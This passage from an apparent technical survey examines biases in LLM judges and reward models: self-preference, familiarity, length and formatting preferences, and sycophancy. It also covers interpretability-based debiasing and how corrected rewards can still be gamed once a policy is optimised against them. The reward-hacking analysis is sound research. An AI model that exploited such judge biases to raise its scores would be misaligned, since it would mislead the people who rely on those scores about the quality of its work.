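The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true author made no measurable difference. Six judges raised their scores from the blind scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores only under "own", while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores only under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

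In a repeat with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised scores for overall quality by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, a smaller effect than before. It lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12.

These experiments show that judges respond to being told who wrote something, which matters when a model reviews work that the prompt identifies as its own. We can learn less from them about ordinary blind judging of prose, because Chae and colleagues removed writing style, the most likely reason a judge would favour its own answers without being told which ones they are.

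### Familiar text

A judge might favour its own answers simply because it finds their wording familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens and $p$ is the judge's own probability for each, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model.

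Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six open models they first tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. The pattern for these four was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, which suggests that they responded more to how familiar the text was than to who wrote it. GPT-4, which showed the most bias in the study, was not among the six because its perplexities were unavailable.

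Awuni and colleagues found the same pattern between models in the same family. The judges gave each token an average probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families (geometric means over the first 400 characters). Adding the difference in likelihood between the two answers to a regression reduced the coefficient for belonging to the same family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

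The 61% is not the share of family preference that familiarity causes. Adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even without confounding. Likelihood may also partly measure quality, since garbled or mistaken answers may be harder for a judge to predict. An experiment would need to rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable without changing their quality, which is difficult.

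Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity doesn't explain self-preference, because the judges should have found their own selections most familiar, yet on average didn't favor them in the blind test. But every selection used the same ready-made sentences in a shuffled order, so the likelihood of the text may have differed little between a judge's own selections and anyone else's. The effect of labels can't be due to familiarity, but it may be a separate bias.

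Even if familiarity explained all of the family preference, models from other families would still be at a disadvantage, because shared origin would affect the verdict through familiarity. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, since hiding the author's name does nothing about familiar wording, while a uniform style might reduce its effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one "attractive" style, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Part of the fall may have come from a smaller difference in quality between the rewritten answers, which lowers the score of any weak judge that makes mistakes.

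### How much of the effect survives

Judges vote for other models' worse answers roughly 85% to 90% as often as they vote for their own worse answers. The difference averages about 5 points, which is similar to the family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points in the crossed panel, although the two studies measure different things. It is about 20 points for some larger models on some tasks and absent for many smaller ones.

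Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They took the rate at which each judge consistently chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it consistently chose a designated answer in pairs written by other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. The most extreme differences were +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat (0.741 − 0.434) and −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.193 − 0.422).

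The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. A preference for long answers therefore adds one win and one loss, and the baseline is the same whether the judge prefers long answers or short ones. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. The positive scores may thus include ordinary length bias, and the negative ones may come from judges that prefer a style different from their own.

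Other studies that compare different judges on the same model's answers also differ on whether judges favour their own or their family's answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards the judge's own family across 7,489 decisions by versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter with its own outputs than the other judges' verdicts would predict. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave its family's outputs a win rate 2.78 points lower than other judges did.

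A preference of a few points can still decide a close contest. Awuni and colleagues compared the average family preference of 6.7 points with a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. The two figures measure different quantities, so they don't show that the leaderboard is wrong. Within the panel, however, using judges related to one of the two competitors changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced set of judges.

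## Testing features found inside the judge

In the tests so far, the auditor changes the answers or their labels and looks at the judge's verdicts. If the judge's weights are available, the auditor can also examine and alter the numbers the network computes on the way to a score. This can show which internal features affect the score, but the confounding problem remains, because a feature that separates high-scored from low-scored answers may represent quality or something that goes with it.

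### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, the base of many open reward models. A linear probe is a direction in this space that goes with some property of the text. *One Bias After Another* uses the simplest kind, which subtracts the average hidden state of answers without the property from that of answers with it:

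$$p=\frac{\bar h_+-\bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+-\bar h_-\rVert}$$

To remove the property, the auditor subtracts the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing is left along that direction.

The answers used to find the direction determine what it contains. Suppose a judge's hidden state has only two entries, correctness and length. In the dataset for judges A and B, long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 40%, so the direction, which is the difference between their average hidden states, is (0.4, 1) and includes some correctness. After the auditor removes this direction, judge A gives about 1.7 points for correctness instead of 2, and subtracts 0.7 for length. Long and short answers now have the same average score only because A penalises length. A direction taken from answers of equal correctness would be (0,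 1), and removing it would leave A unchanged and take away all of B's points.

With a probe, the auditor has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues applied to text embeddings, can instead break hidden states into thousands of features without being told what to look for:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

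Here $z$ contains the features, which a language model usually names from examples, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$.

These names can be misleading. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features. One feature with a positive weight is named "calculations and programming", but two of its three published examples contain a boxed final answer. Another, "ethical considerations", is active on a stock offer to answer further questions. Zhang and colleagues call these features positive because their activity correlates with human preference, but so does length in many datasets.

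### The solution-completeness study

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning and then tested them. They took 2,000 solutions that models had written during reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 3. They counted the half with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and the half with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad. They ran the solutions through Llama 3.1 8B and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features to reconstruct the model's hidden states at layer 22. They used the rewards to select the solutions, but not in the autoencoder's training objective.

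Nagilla and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when every point lies much closer to its own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. The score was 0.005 across all the features. They then kept only the features that separated the classes individually and used UMAP, a method that places similar points near each other on a map. The score rose to 0.79.

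The controls suggest a less interesting explanation than good reasoning.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier that uses only words and phrases, cross-validated | AUC 0.83 |
| The same kind of classifier on held-out solutions | AUC 0.75 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | AUC 0.70 |
| Length alone | AUC 0.60 |
| Autoencoder that never saw the reward | Silhouette 0.01, and no feature passed the selection test |

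Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and 100% closed the reasoning section, compared with 83%. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly separate complete solutions from incomplete ones.

The controls clearly show that one can tell the classes apart without access to reasoning inside the model. They show less clearly what role completeness plays. Removing the answer and structure cues from the text left the classifier's AUC at 0.83, so other wording must also differ between the classes. The AUC of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20. Completeness is also partly a matter of quality, since a solution that stops before its answer is worse. Because silhouette scores and AUC measure different things, the results don't show whether the selected features would predict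 the reward better than the text does.

Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-blind autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, while theirs had learned from the 2,000 solutions. The difference in results could therefore come from the reward filter or from training on mathematical solutions of any kind. They also selected and scored the features on the same data, in single runs. The hidden states came from a general language model processing reasoning traces, not from a judge comparing preference pairs, so the study doesn't show what any reward model rewards.

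### A procedure for internal features

An auditor can use these controls to test any feature that seems to represent quality. The auditor first trains two classifiers to predict the same labels from the text alone, one using the words of the answers and the other using only length, formatting and whether the answer is finished. The auditor then reports their accuracy in the same units as the accuracy of the internal features. If the internal features predict the labels no better than these classifiers, there is no reason yet to think they represent anything deeper.

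The auditor should select features on one set of prompts and score them on another. With 16,384 irrelevant features, a test at the 5% level would select about 819 by chance, and these would separate the classes in the data used to select them. All answers to one prompt should be in the same set, because otherwise a feature for the topic can look like a feature for quality. The auditor can also shuffle the labels within each prompt and repeat the whole selection to measure how much separation selection alone produces.

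For the reward-blind comparison, the auditor should train a second autoencoder on the same kind and quantity of answers, with the same settings, but without selecting the answers by reward. The solution-completeness study lacked this control.

Next, the auditor should compare good and bad solutions that match on the suspected surface feature, and solutions of equal quality that differ on it. In Nagilla and colleagues' data, about 990 good solutions and 690 bad ones have a boxed answer. If the selected features separate these two groups, they respond to something besides the box. If a feature's activity differs between boxed and unboxed solutions that are equally correct, the feature responds at least partly to form.

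None of this shows that a judge uses the feature, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the score. To test whether it does, the auditor suppresses the feature and has the judge score the answers again. If the feature carries only style, accuracy should rise on the Hard pairs in *RM-Bench*, where style favours the incorrect answer, fall on the Easy pairs and stay the same on the Normal pairs.

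If accuracy falls on Normal pairs, the feature may also have carried information about quality, or the intervention may have damaged the network. Suppressing randomly chosen features that are about as active can help tell which, because general damage would lower accuracy in that test too. If the intervention uses an autoencoder, the auditor should also score the answers after reconstruction with nothing suppressed, since the reconstruction $\hat h$ never matches $h$ exactly.

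### Suppressing format features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used this kind of intervention to reduce a preference for markdown. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in markdown and then removed the markup without changing the words. For each feature of an existing autoencoder, they calculated how much more active it was on the markdown version and scored it by

$$\text{score}_j=\frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j+\epsilon}$$

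where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average increase, $\bar\sigma_j$ measures how much the increase varies between pairs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Sun and colleagues rescaled both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. They set the ten highest-scoring features in the first ten layers to zero and let the reward model continue from the reconstructed hidden states.

Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. This is roughly what we would expect if the features mainly carried formatting. The fall on Normal pairs is small but appeared in all six models, so the features may overlap somewhat with quality, or reconstruction may have done some damage. Reconstruction alone changed the scores of one Skywork model by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the early layers.

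For that Skywork model, Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 56.5%. By the log-odds estimate, style initially had as much effect as correctness, and afterward about two-thirds as much. Part of the remaining effect is probably due to length, because the elaborate answers in *RM-Bench* are often longer as well as more heavily formatted, and the 500 pairs could reveal only the effect of markup.

The choice of features was not very stable. With 100 pairs instead of 500, only six of the ten features were the same, and the gain on Hard pairs was 1.4 points instead of 9.2. Features chosen using *RM-Bench* itself gave a larger gain of 13.2 points, but that test used the benchmark for both selection and testing.

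Features can also play different roles in different judges. Sun and colleagues applied the ten features from the Skywork model to a reward model from the Tulu 3 series:

| Features suppressed in the Tulu model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Its own ten | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Skywork's ten | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Skywork's features gave by far the largest gain on Hard pairs, but they lowered the model's accuracy on Normal pairs by 10.4 points. Easy accuracy also fell below Normal accuracy, which suggests that the model had begun to penalise elaborate answers. Sun and colleagues think the features also carried signals that this model used to assess clarity or structure. Their published examples make some overlap plausible, since one feature is active on headers and code blocks, mostly in software documentation.

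A smaller experiment tested politeness. When GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers in 200 pairs, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing the model's politeness features raised it to 66.0%. These are changes of only nine and ten pairs. The results also don't include the suppressed model's accuracy on the original pairs, which would show whether suppression lowers accuracy when no politeness has been added.

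### Suppression and learned correction

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make a judge reverse its verdict after an edit that should not matter. The reward model had judged all the original pairs correctly. In one test, the researchers gave the better answer a warning that it might be harmful and the worse one a statement that it was helpful and safe. In another, GPT-4o paraphrased words that strongly influenced the score, continuing until the verdict changed.

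The next test used a small classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For paraphrases of safety-related answers, on pairs kept out of training, the classifier was 50.9% accurate using the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 94.6% accurate using the autoencoder's features. The features therefore contain traces of the paraphrasing that a small classifier can detect. This doesn't show that those traces caused the reversals, and a classifier given only the text might detect the paraphrasing equally well.

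The researchers compared two remedies. One suppresses the features whose activity rises most after the edits. The other leaves the hidden states unchanged and adds to the score a learned correction calculated from all the features. The table gives accuracy for the added warnings and assurances and, in the last column, on RewardBench 2.

| Skywork reward model | Remedy | Unaltered pairs | Altered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
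|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 100% | 0% | 87.0% |
| | Suppression | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| | Learned correction | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | None | 100% | 0% | 83.0% |
| | Suppression | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| | Learned correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

The 100% and 0% figures result from how the pairs were chosen, so even random changes to the scores would lower the first and raise the second. RewardBench 2 is a better measure of the harm from suppression, which lowered the Qwen model's accuracy there by 25 points. Either the suppressed features helped the model judge ordinary answers, or the intervention damaged the model.

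The learned correction seems far better, but its training also has a confound. The warning was always on the better answer and the assurance always on the worse one. A correction that rewarded warnings and penalised assurances would therefore do as well on these pairs as one that made the judge ignore both. The auditor could tell the two apart by attaching the warning to the worse answer and checking whether the corrected judge still chooses the better one.

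### Removing single directions from five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models: three from Skywork, one from AllenAI and an older model called DeBERTa. It removes linear directions from the final hidden state, just before the network computes the score, and calls this mechanistic reward shaping.

To test length, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve each school mathematics problem 100 times, then chose one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words, respectively. The model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The length direction is the difference between the expanded and original correct solutions, so it comes from answers matched on correctness. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the researchers removed this direction.

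| Reward model | Original correct solution | Expanded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

On this task, DeBERTa behaves like judge B. It chose the correct solution far more often when that solution was longer, and without the length direction it did no better than guessing. Its 37-point loss therefore shows that it had relied on length to choose correctly, and is not evidence that the length direction overlaps with quality. The four newer models penalised the expanded solutions. Removing the direction reduced this penalty while barely reducing accuracy on the original solutions, so in these models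 the length penalty and the recognition of correct mathematics seem largely separate. However, the expansion may have changed more than length, and no pair had a long incorrect solution.

On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction raised the correlation between score and length from a raw value of 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model, which penalised length in the mathematics test. For DeBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07. A judge that penalises length, at least on some kinds of prompt, can therefore still show a positive raw correlation between score and length.

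Across the five models, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper counts this as no meaningful loss because it is within 5 points, a generous margin given that about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points, possibly because the direction contains some useful information or because mathematics solutions are a poor fit for ordinary chat. In best-of-N sampling with 64 solutions per problem, removing the direction raised average accuracy on new mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%.

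These small losses cast doubt on Sun and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse features. They drew it after subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain answers from the hidden states, which lowered average accuracy on *RM-Bench* to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, including plain ones, and later layers then processed the altered states. If they had instead subtracted it at the final layer of a reward model with a linear score, all scores would have changed equally and the ranking would have stayed the same. The drop in accuracy may therefore come more from disrupting the later layers than from an overlap between formatting and quality.

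### When the direction carries useful information

The same method also worked for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Removing a hedging direction reduced the change to between −1.8 and +3.6 points. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the removal, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it could and 33.7% when it could not. Its strong general preference for directness had apparently hidden a weaker but more useful response to uncertainty.

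Stated confidence overlaps more with quality. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model was right. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal ($\alpha=0.5$) left it unchanged. The directions partly encoded a preference for confident answers, but in Skywork Llama much of what they encoded was information about correctness. The best removal strength differs between models, so an auditor needs separate data to choose it.

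Removal failed for sycophancy. Each prompt included an answer suggested by the user, and the direction separated answers that agreed with the suggestion from those that did not. With nothing removed, the models scored an incorrect suggestion highest in 24% to 63% of the cases where they could otherwise identify the correct answer. Removing the direction from the AllenAI model on MMLU reduced this rate from 50.0% to 36.2%. But in cases where the model was wrong and the user was right, agreement fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. The direction captured agreement with both correct and incorrect suggestions, so removing it reduced useful agreement more than harmful agreement. A better probe would compare agreement with correct suggestions to agreement with incorrect ones, but its direction would then have to include correctness, which the judge is supposed to keep.

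## Removing a feature and checking what the judge then rewards

To keep a judge from responding to length or formatting, developers can suppress features inside its network, adjust its scores, or change the pairs it learns from. After any of these corrections, the judge can pass an audit and still reward the wrong things once someone trains a language model to get high scores from it.

### Subtracting length from the score

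A developer can estimate how many points a judge gives for length and subtract them. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the estimate with LOESS, which fits a smooth curve to the scores of many answers plotted against their lengths. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at that answer's length, so the judge needs no retraining.

This correction treats the whole curve as bias, which is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average. In the invented dataset, long answers are correct more often. With only two lengths, the correction subtracts the difference between their average scores from every long answer's score. That difference is 0.8 points for judge A, which rewards only correctness, and 2.4 points for judge C, which rewards both correctness and length.

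| Type of answer | A before | A after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Long, incorrect | 0 | −0.8 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Short, correct | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each judge now gives long and short answers the same average score. Judge C also becomes more accurate, because it no longer scores a long incorrect answer above a short correct one. But both judges now penalise length. When two answers are both correct, A scores the shorter one 0.8 points higher and C scores it 0.4 points higher. Neither the correlation between score and length nor the accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect answers would reveal this.

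Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models with best-of-N sampling. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation after calibration was negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correlation after calibration was positive for all five and stronger than before for the same four. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose in two cases and fell in two, and one reward model's choices on GSM8K became 3.6 points less accurate.

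A correlation across all answers mixes differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Suppose length doesn't affect a judge's scores, but the judge gives 0 points to two answers to a factual question, of 50 and 100 words, and 3 points to two essays on another prompt, of 400 and 450 words. The 3-point gap isn't meaningful because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A straight line fitted to the four scores still rises by 0.0084 points per word. After this length effect is subtracted, the adjusted scores favor the shorter answer to each prompt by 0.42 points. Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so this bias would affect every choice. The developer can avoid it by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the effect, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

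### Training on answers from other prompts

A developer can also add training pairs in which length and formatting no longer predict the winner, instead of adjusting scores. For each preference pair, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) borrows the preferred and rejected answers from two other randomly chosen pairs, which have different prompts. Each of the prompt's own two answers is labeled better than each of the four borrowed ones. This gives eight new pairs, in which a long answer that won under its own prompt loses under a different prompt. The six possible pairs of borrowed answers are labeled as ties.

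The construction defines quality as whatever depends on the prompt, but some aspects of quality depend little on it. The construction treats two off-topic answers as equally good even if one is accurate and the other makes many false medical claims. It also assumes that a rejected answer is still acceptable, and so deserves to beat an off-topic one. This is usually reasonable, because a language model wrote the rejected answer for that prompt.

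Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on these pairs removes any causal effect of prompt-independent features on the predicted preference. That seems too strong, because a judge could give on-topic answers a large bonus and reward length only in those answers. This judge would handle all the added pairs correctly, including the ties, and still favour the longer answer in the original pairs.

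Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 that compares two answers directly. Most of the added pairs were too easy to teach the judge much, so they kept only those on which the original judge's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and accuracy on hard chat pairs rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy there didn't rise, but not why it fell. Comparisons with off-topic answers may also have taught the judge to check the topic rather than the steps of an argument.

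Liu and colleagues also had each judge choose the best of 64 answers. The new judge's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 62.8% on AlpacaEval and averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 40.5% and 2,992 characters for the original judge's. The researchers then used each judge to label pairs for DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The trained model's win rate was 33.5% with the original judge's labels and 52.5% with the new judge's. Without the ties, the new judge's labels gave 51.7%, so the pairs of on-topic and off-topic answers probably produced most of the improvement.

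In a further test, the experimenters added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. The judge trained with borrowed answers was less likely than the ordinary judge to select answers containing the phrase. This is useful evidence because the experimenters knew the phrase had nothing to do with quality.

### Changing length and content separately

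In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) rewrite answers to build two types of pairs. One type keeps the meaning and changes the length, for example by adding or removing filler. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information. They sort answers into five length bands and treat those in the same band as equal in length. They use a classifier to check whether the rewriting has preserved the meaning.

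Kim and colleagues also use the rewrites to decide which existing preferences to correct. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B, they make several versions of each answer with different lengths and have the judge compare them again. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the verdict, they attribute the original preference to length and add a training pair in which B beats a version of A rewritten to B's length. They add further pairs to teach the judge to prefer an answer to a degraded version of the same length.

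Removing length works as intended with the invented judge C. C gives a long incorrect answer 2 points and a short correct one 1 point, but the incorrect answer would score 0 if it were short, so the verdict changes to favor the correct answer. If the long answer is correct and the short one incorrect, C prefers the correct answer at either length, so the verdict stays the same.

The method assumes that, between answers of about the same length, the judge's preference reflects content quality. This is risky because the new label matches the judge's own verdict and no person checks it. If the judge also rewards a confident tone, the verdict may flip to a confident but mistaken answer, and training will reinforce the preference for that tone. A rewrite that loses an important detail could also cause a flip. Kim and colleagues report that their method reduced length bias in the reward model and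 that language models trained with it gave more concise answers.

### Editing the attributes of quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, which edits quality instead of surface features. A language model lists the attributes that matter for answering a question, such as factuality or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute, and the better version is marked as the winner of a new pair. Since a clearer answer may also be longer, Crome places the same two answers under an unrelated question and marks them as a tie, to discourage the judge from rewarding the extra length.

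Crome assumes that true quality depends only on attributes that the language model can identify, and that this relationship would hold with different annotators or writers. Developers therefore don't need a list of surface features to remove. But if the language model wrongly identifies an assertive tone as a mark of quality, Crome will teach the judge to reward it. Crome's ties also share a weakness with those in RRM, because a judge can ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones.

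The paper reports gains on RewardBench of up to 13.2% for safety and 7.2% for reasoning. It gives the largest average gain as 5.4% in most places but 4.5% in one place. RRM lost accuracy on reasoning. The improvement in this paper may come from training on small errors in on-topic answers, although the two papers used different baselines.

### What optimisation does to a corrected judge

Most of these results come from fixed test pairs, which can miss what happens when a system learns to maximise the score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2022 study of simulated control tasks, gives an early example. Its learned rewards predicted held-out preferences accurately, but systems trained on them behaved badly. The researchers had not tried to correct those rewards, whereas Lamparth and colleagues ask what can go wrong when someone removes a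 bias from a reward and then trains a system on the corrected reward.

Training usually balances the judge's score against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which is called the reference policy. For a score $\tilde R$, the best balance is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=1$, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to it. The answers of the trained model make up the policy-induced distribution. They may differ greatly from the audit distribution.

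To define what a correction removes, Lamparth and colleagues use linear reliance, the coefficients in a regression of the score on a list of features $\Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)$:

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R]$$

The averages are over the audit distribution. To remove feature $i$, the developer subtracts its part of the score, an operation called a projection:

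$$\tilde R'=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i$$

If the list contains length and correctness, judge C's coefficients are 2 for length and 1 for correctness. The projection subtracts 2 points from long answers, leaving a judge that rewards only correctness. Calibration subtracted 2.4 points because it used length alone.

The projection sets the length coefficient on the audit answers to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A check of that coefficient on the same answers therefore always passes, even if the correction does harm in training.

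Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by comparing a model trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original. They use the change in average true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change in the average level of each remaining spurious feature, $\Delta_j$. A feature is spurious if it adds nothing to expected quality given the other features.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
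|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In substitution, the model stops gaining points from length and starts gaining them another way, such as by sounding more confident. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. To find out which, the developer can try subtracting different fractions of the estimated contribution. If some partial removal gives a higher true reward than no removal, the full correction went too far. If none does, the feature was probably useful.

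### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful removal, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit answer. Their proof needs only three features, which we can call length ($\phi_1$), confidence ($\phi_2$) and correctness ($\phi_3$). The features are independent and normally distributed across the audit answers. The true reward is $\phi_3$, and the judge's score is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3$. Removing length leaves the score $\phi_2+\phi_3$.

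A developer now uses the corrected judge to train four language models, which differ only in how length correlates with the other features in their answers. If $\Sigma$ contains those correlations, training on a score with coefficients $c$ shifts the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$. The correction changes $c$ from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so

$$\Delta_2=-\Sigma_{12}/\beta,\qquad \Delta J=-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$$

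where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the correlation between length and confidence, and $\Sigma_{13}$ the correlation between length and correctness. If a model's longer answers are more often correct, rewarding length also raises correctness, and ending the reward lowers it. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$. The proof allows any small positive number in place of the ¼.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
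|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | 0 | +½ | Successful removal |
| ½ | −½ | −½ | +½ | Contaminated success |
| ½ | ¼ | −½ | −¼ | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit answers, features and true rewards, and their scores match both before and after the correction, so any accuracy, win rate or correlation calculated from them is also the same. Adding more audit answers or features to the benchmark would not help, because the outcome depends on which language model the developer trains.

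The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, but it still counts because the definition includes changes in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −½ instead, confidence would rise and the proof would still work.

The theorem shows that outcomes can differ even when audits are identical, but not how often this happens in practice. It also assumes that the audit answers come from a different source than the reference policy. If the auditor tests the judge on the reference policy's answers and knows $\beta$, they can estimate what the trained model will produce by weighting each answer by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

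Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores, which affects training. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. In the earlier example, the better answer would become 2.7 times as likely instead of 7.4 times. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a developer should report their standard deviation before and after the removal.

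The choice of audit data can also change the outcome. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues made the judge's score depend on both the targeted feature and its square, so the estimated reliance on the feature depended on the feature's values in the audit answers. Moving the average of those values from −1.5 to 0 changed the estimated reliance from −1.4 to +1.0. This changed the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution, although the original judge and the reference policy stayed the same.

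A second theorem states that an auditor can identify the outcome from the distributions of answers the policies produce, given the true reward and a list of spurious features to track. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$, which are averages over those answers. In practice, it is difficult to measure the true reward and choose which features to list. A correction that passes the audit has caused no substitution among the measured features, but it may have caused substitution involving features that were not measured.

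### A length penalty that raised confidence

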